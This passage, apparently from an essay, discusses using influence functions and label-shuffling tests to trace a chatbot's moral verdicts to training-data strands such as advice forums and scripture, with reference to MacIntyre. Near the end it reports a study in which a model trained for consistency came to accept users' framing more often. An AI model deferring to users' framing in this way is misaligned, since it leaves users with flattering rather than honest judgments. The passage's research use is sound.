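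The labels determine which groups the researcher can compare, but not whether those groups affect the model differently. To check, the researcher can shuffle the labels among documents with the same topic and format, recompute the gap between the two profiles, and repeat this 999 times. If only ten shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, chance grouping is a poor explanation (p = 0.011). A second team should also label the documents by ancestry, without seeing the scores, so that readers can see whether the gap also appears with independent labels.

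The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that the four strands are the natural divisions of moral thought, which no influence score could establish. But shared ancestry is consistent with MacIntyre's thesis that modern moral arguments use pieces of an older scheme, since pieces of one scheme ought to be related.

### Does the origin of a verdict matter?

Another objection is that the source of a verdict doesn't settle whether it is correct. Strangers on Reddit may be right about the wedding speech, so tracing the verdict to them doesn't show that the model was wrong to excuse the lie.

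This is true, but the origin can still affect how strong the model's answer is as evidence. Suppose removal and rewriting show that the model outputs "permissible" because forum users reassure anyone who tells a story about themselves. It would then have output "permissible" whether or not the lie was excusable, so the answer gives the user no reason to feel excused. If the verdict came instead from threads in which people weighed the friend's feelings against her need to know, their reasons would partly support the answer. The mapping doesn't replace an argument about the lie in either case.

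According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, MacIntyre criticises followers of Nietzsche who use the history of morals to undermine moral convictions, because they have to exempt their own claims from the same treatment. He thinks history can also support a tradition, if it shows that the tradition overcame its earlier failures. When he uses history against modern morality, he adds the premise that its rules made sense only with a view of human purpose that modern philosophers gave up. Someone who uses the training data to criticise the model's verdict would need a similar premise about what the verdict depends on.

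### What a developer could do with it

A confirmed mapping would mainly help a developer find related failures. If forum-like wording makes the model lenient about the wedding speech, the developer can test questions about promises, gossip and borrowed money in the same two styles. One possible repair is to fine-tune the model on examples that give both versions of a question the same answer. The developer might instead leave the verdicts alone and train the model to mention the disagreement, so that a user who asks for reassurance learns that many religious writers and some philosophers would not give it.

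The mapping can't show which verdict the developer should keep. Greater consistency also doesn't mean better judgment. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that, after training that made its verdicts more consistent, their model accepted users' framing of a problem more often and became worse at identifying the morals of fables.

Deleting a strand would be a crude remedy, because a model also learns from advice forums how people describe their troubles, and users ask about scripture. It could also be a mistake, since Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions may identify the wrong data and so lead to unfair compensation, unwarranted blame or the removal of harmless text. Even at 86% confidence, a developer would wrongly blame rival strands about one time in seven. That error rate may be acceptable for choosing what to test next, but not for telling a religious community that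 its scriptures made a chatbot harsh.
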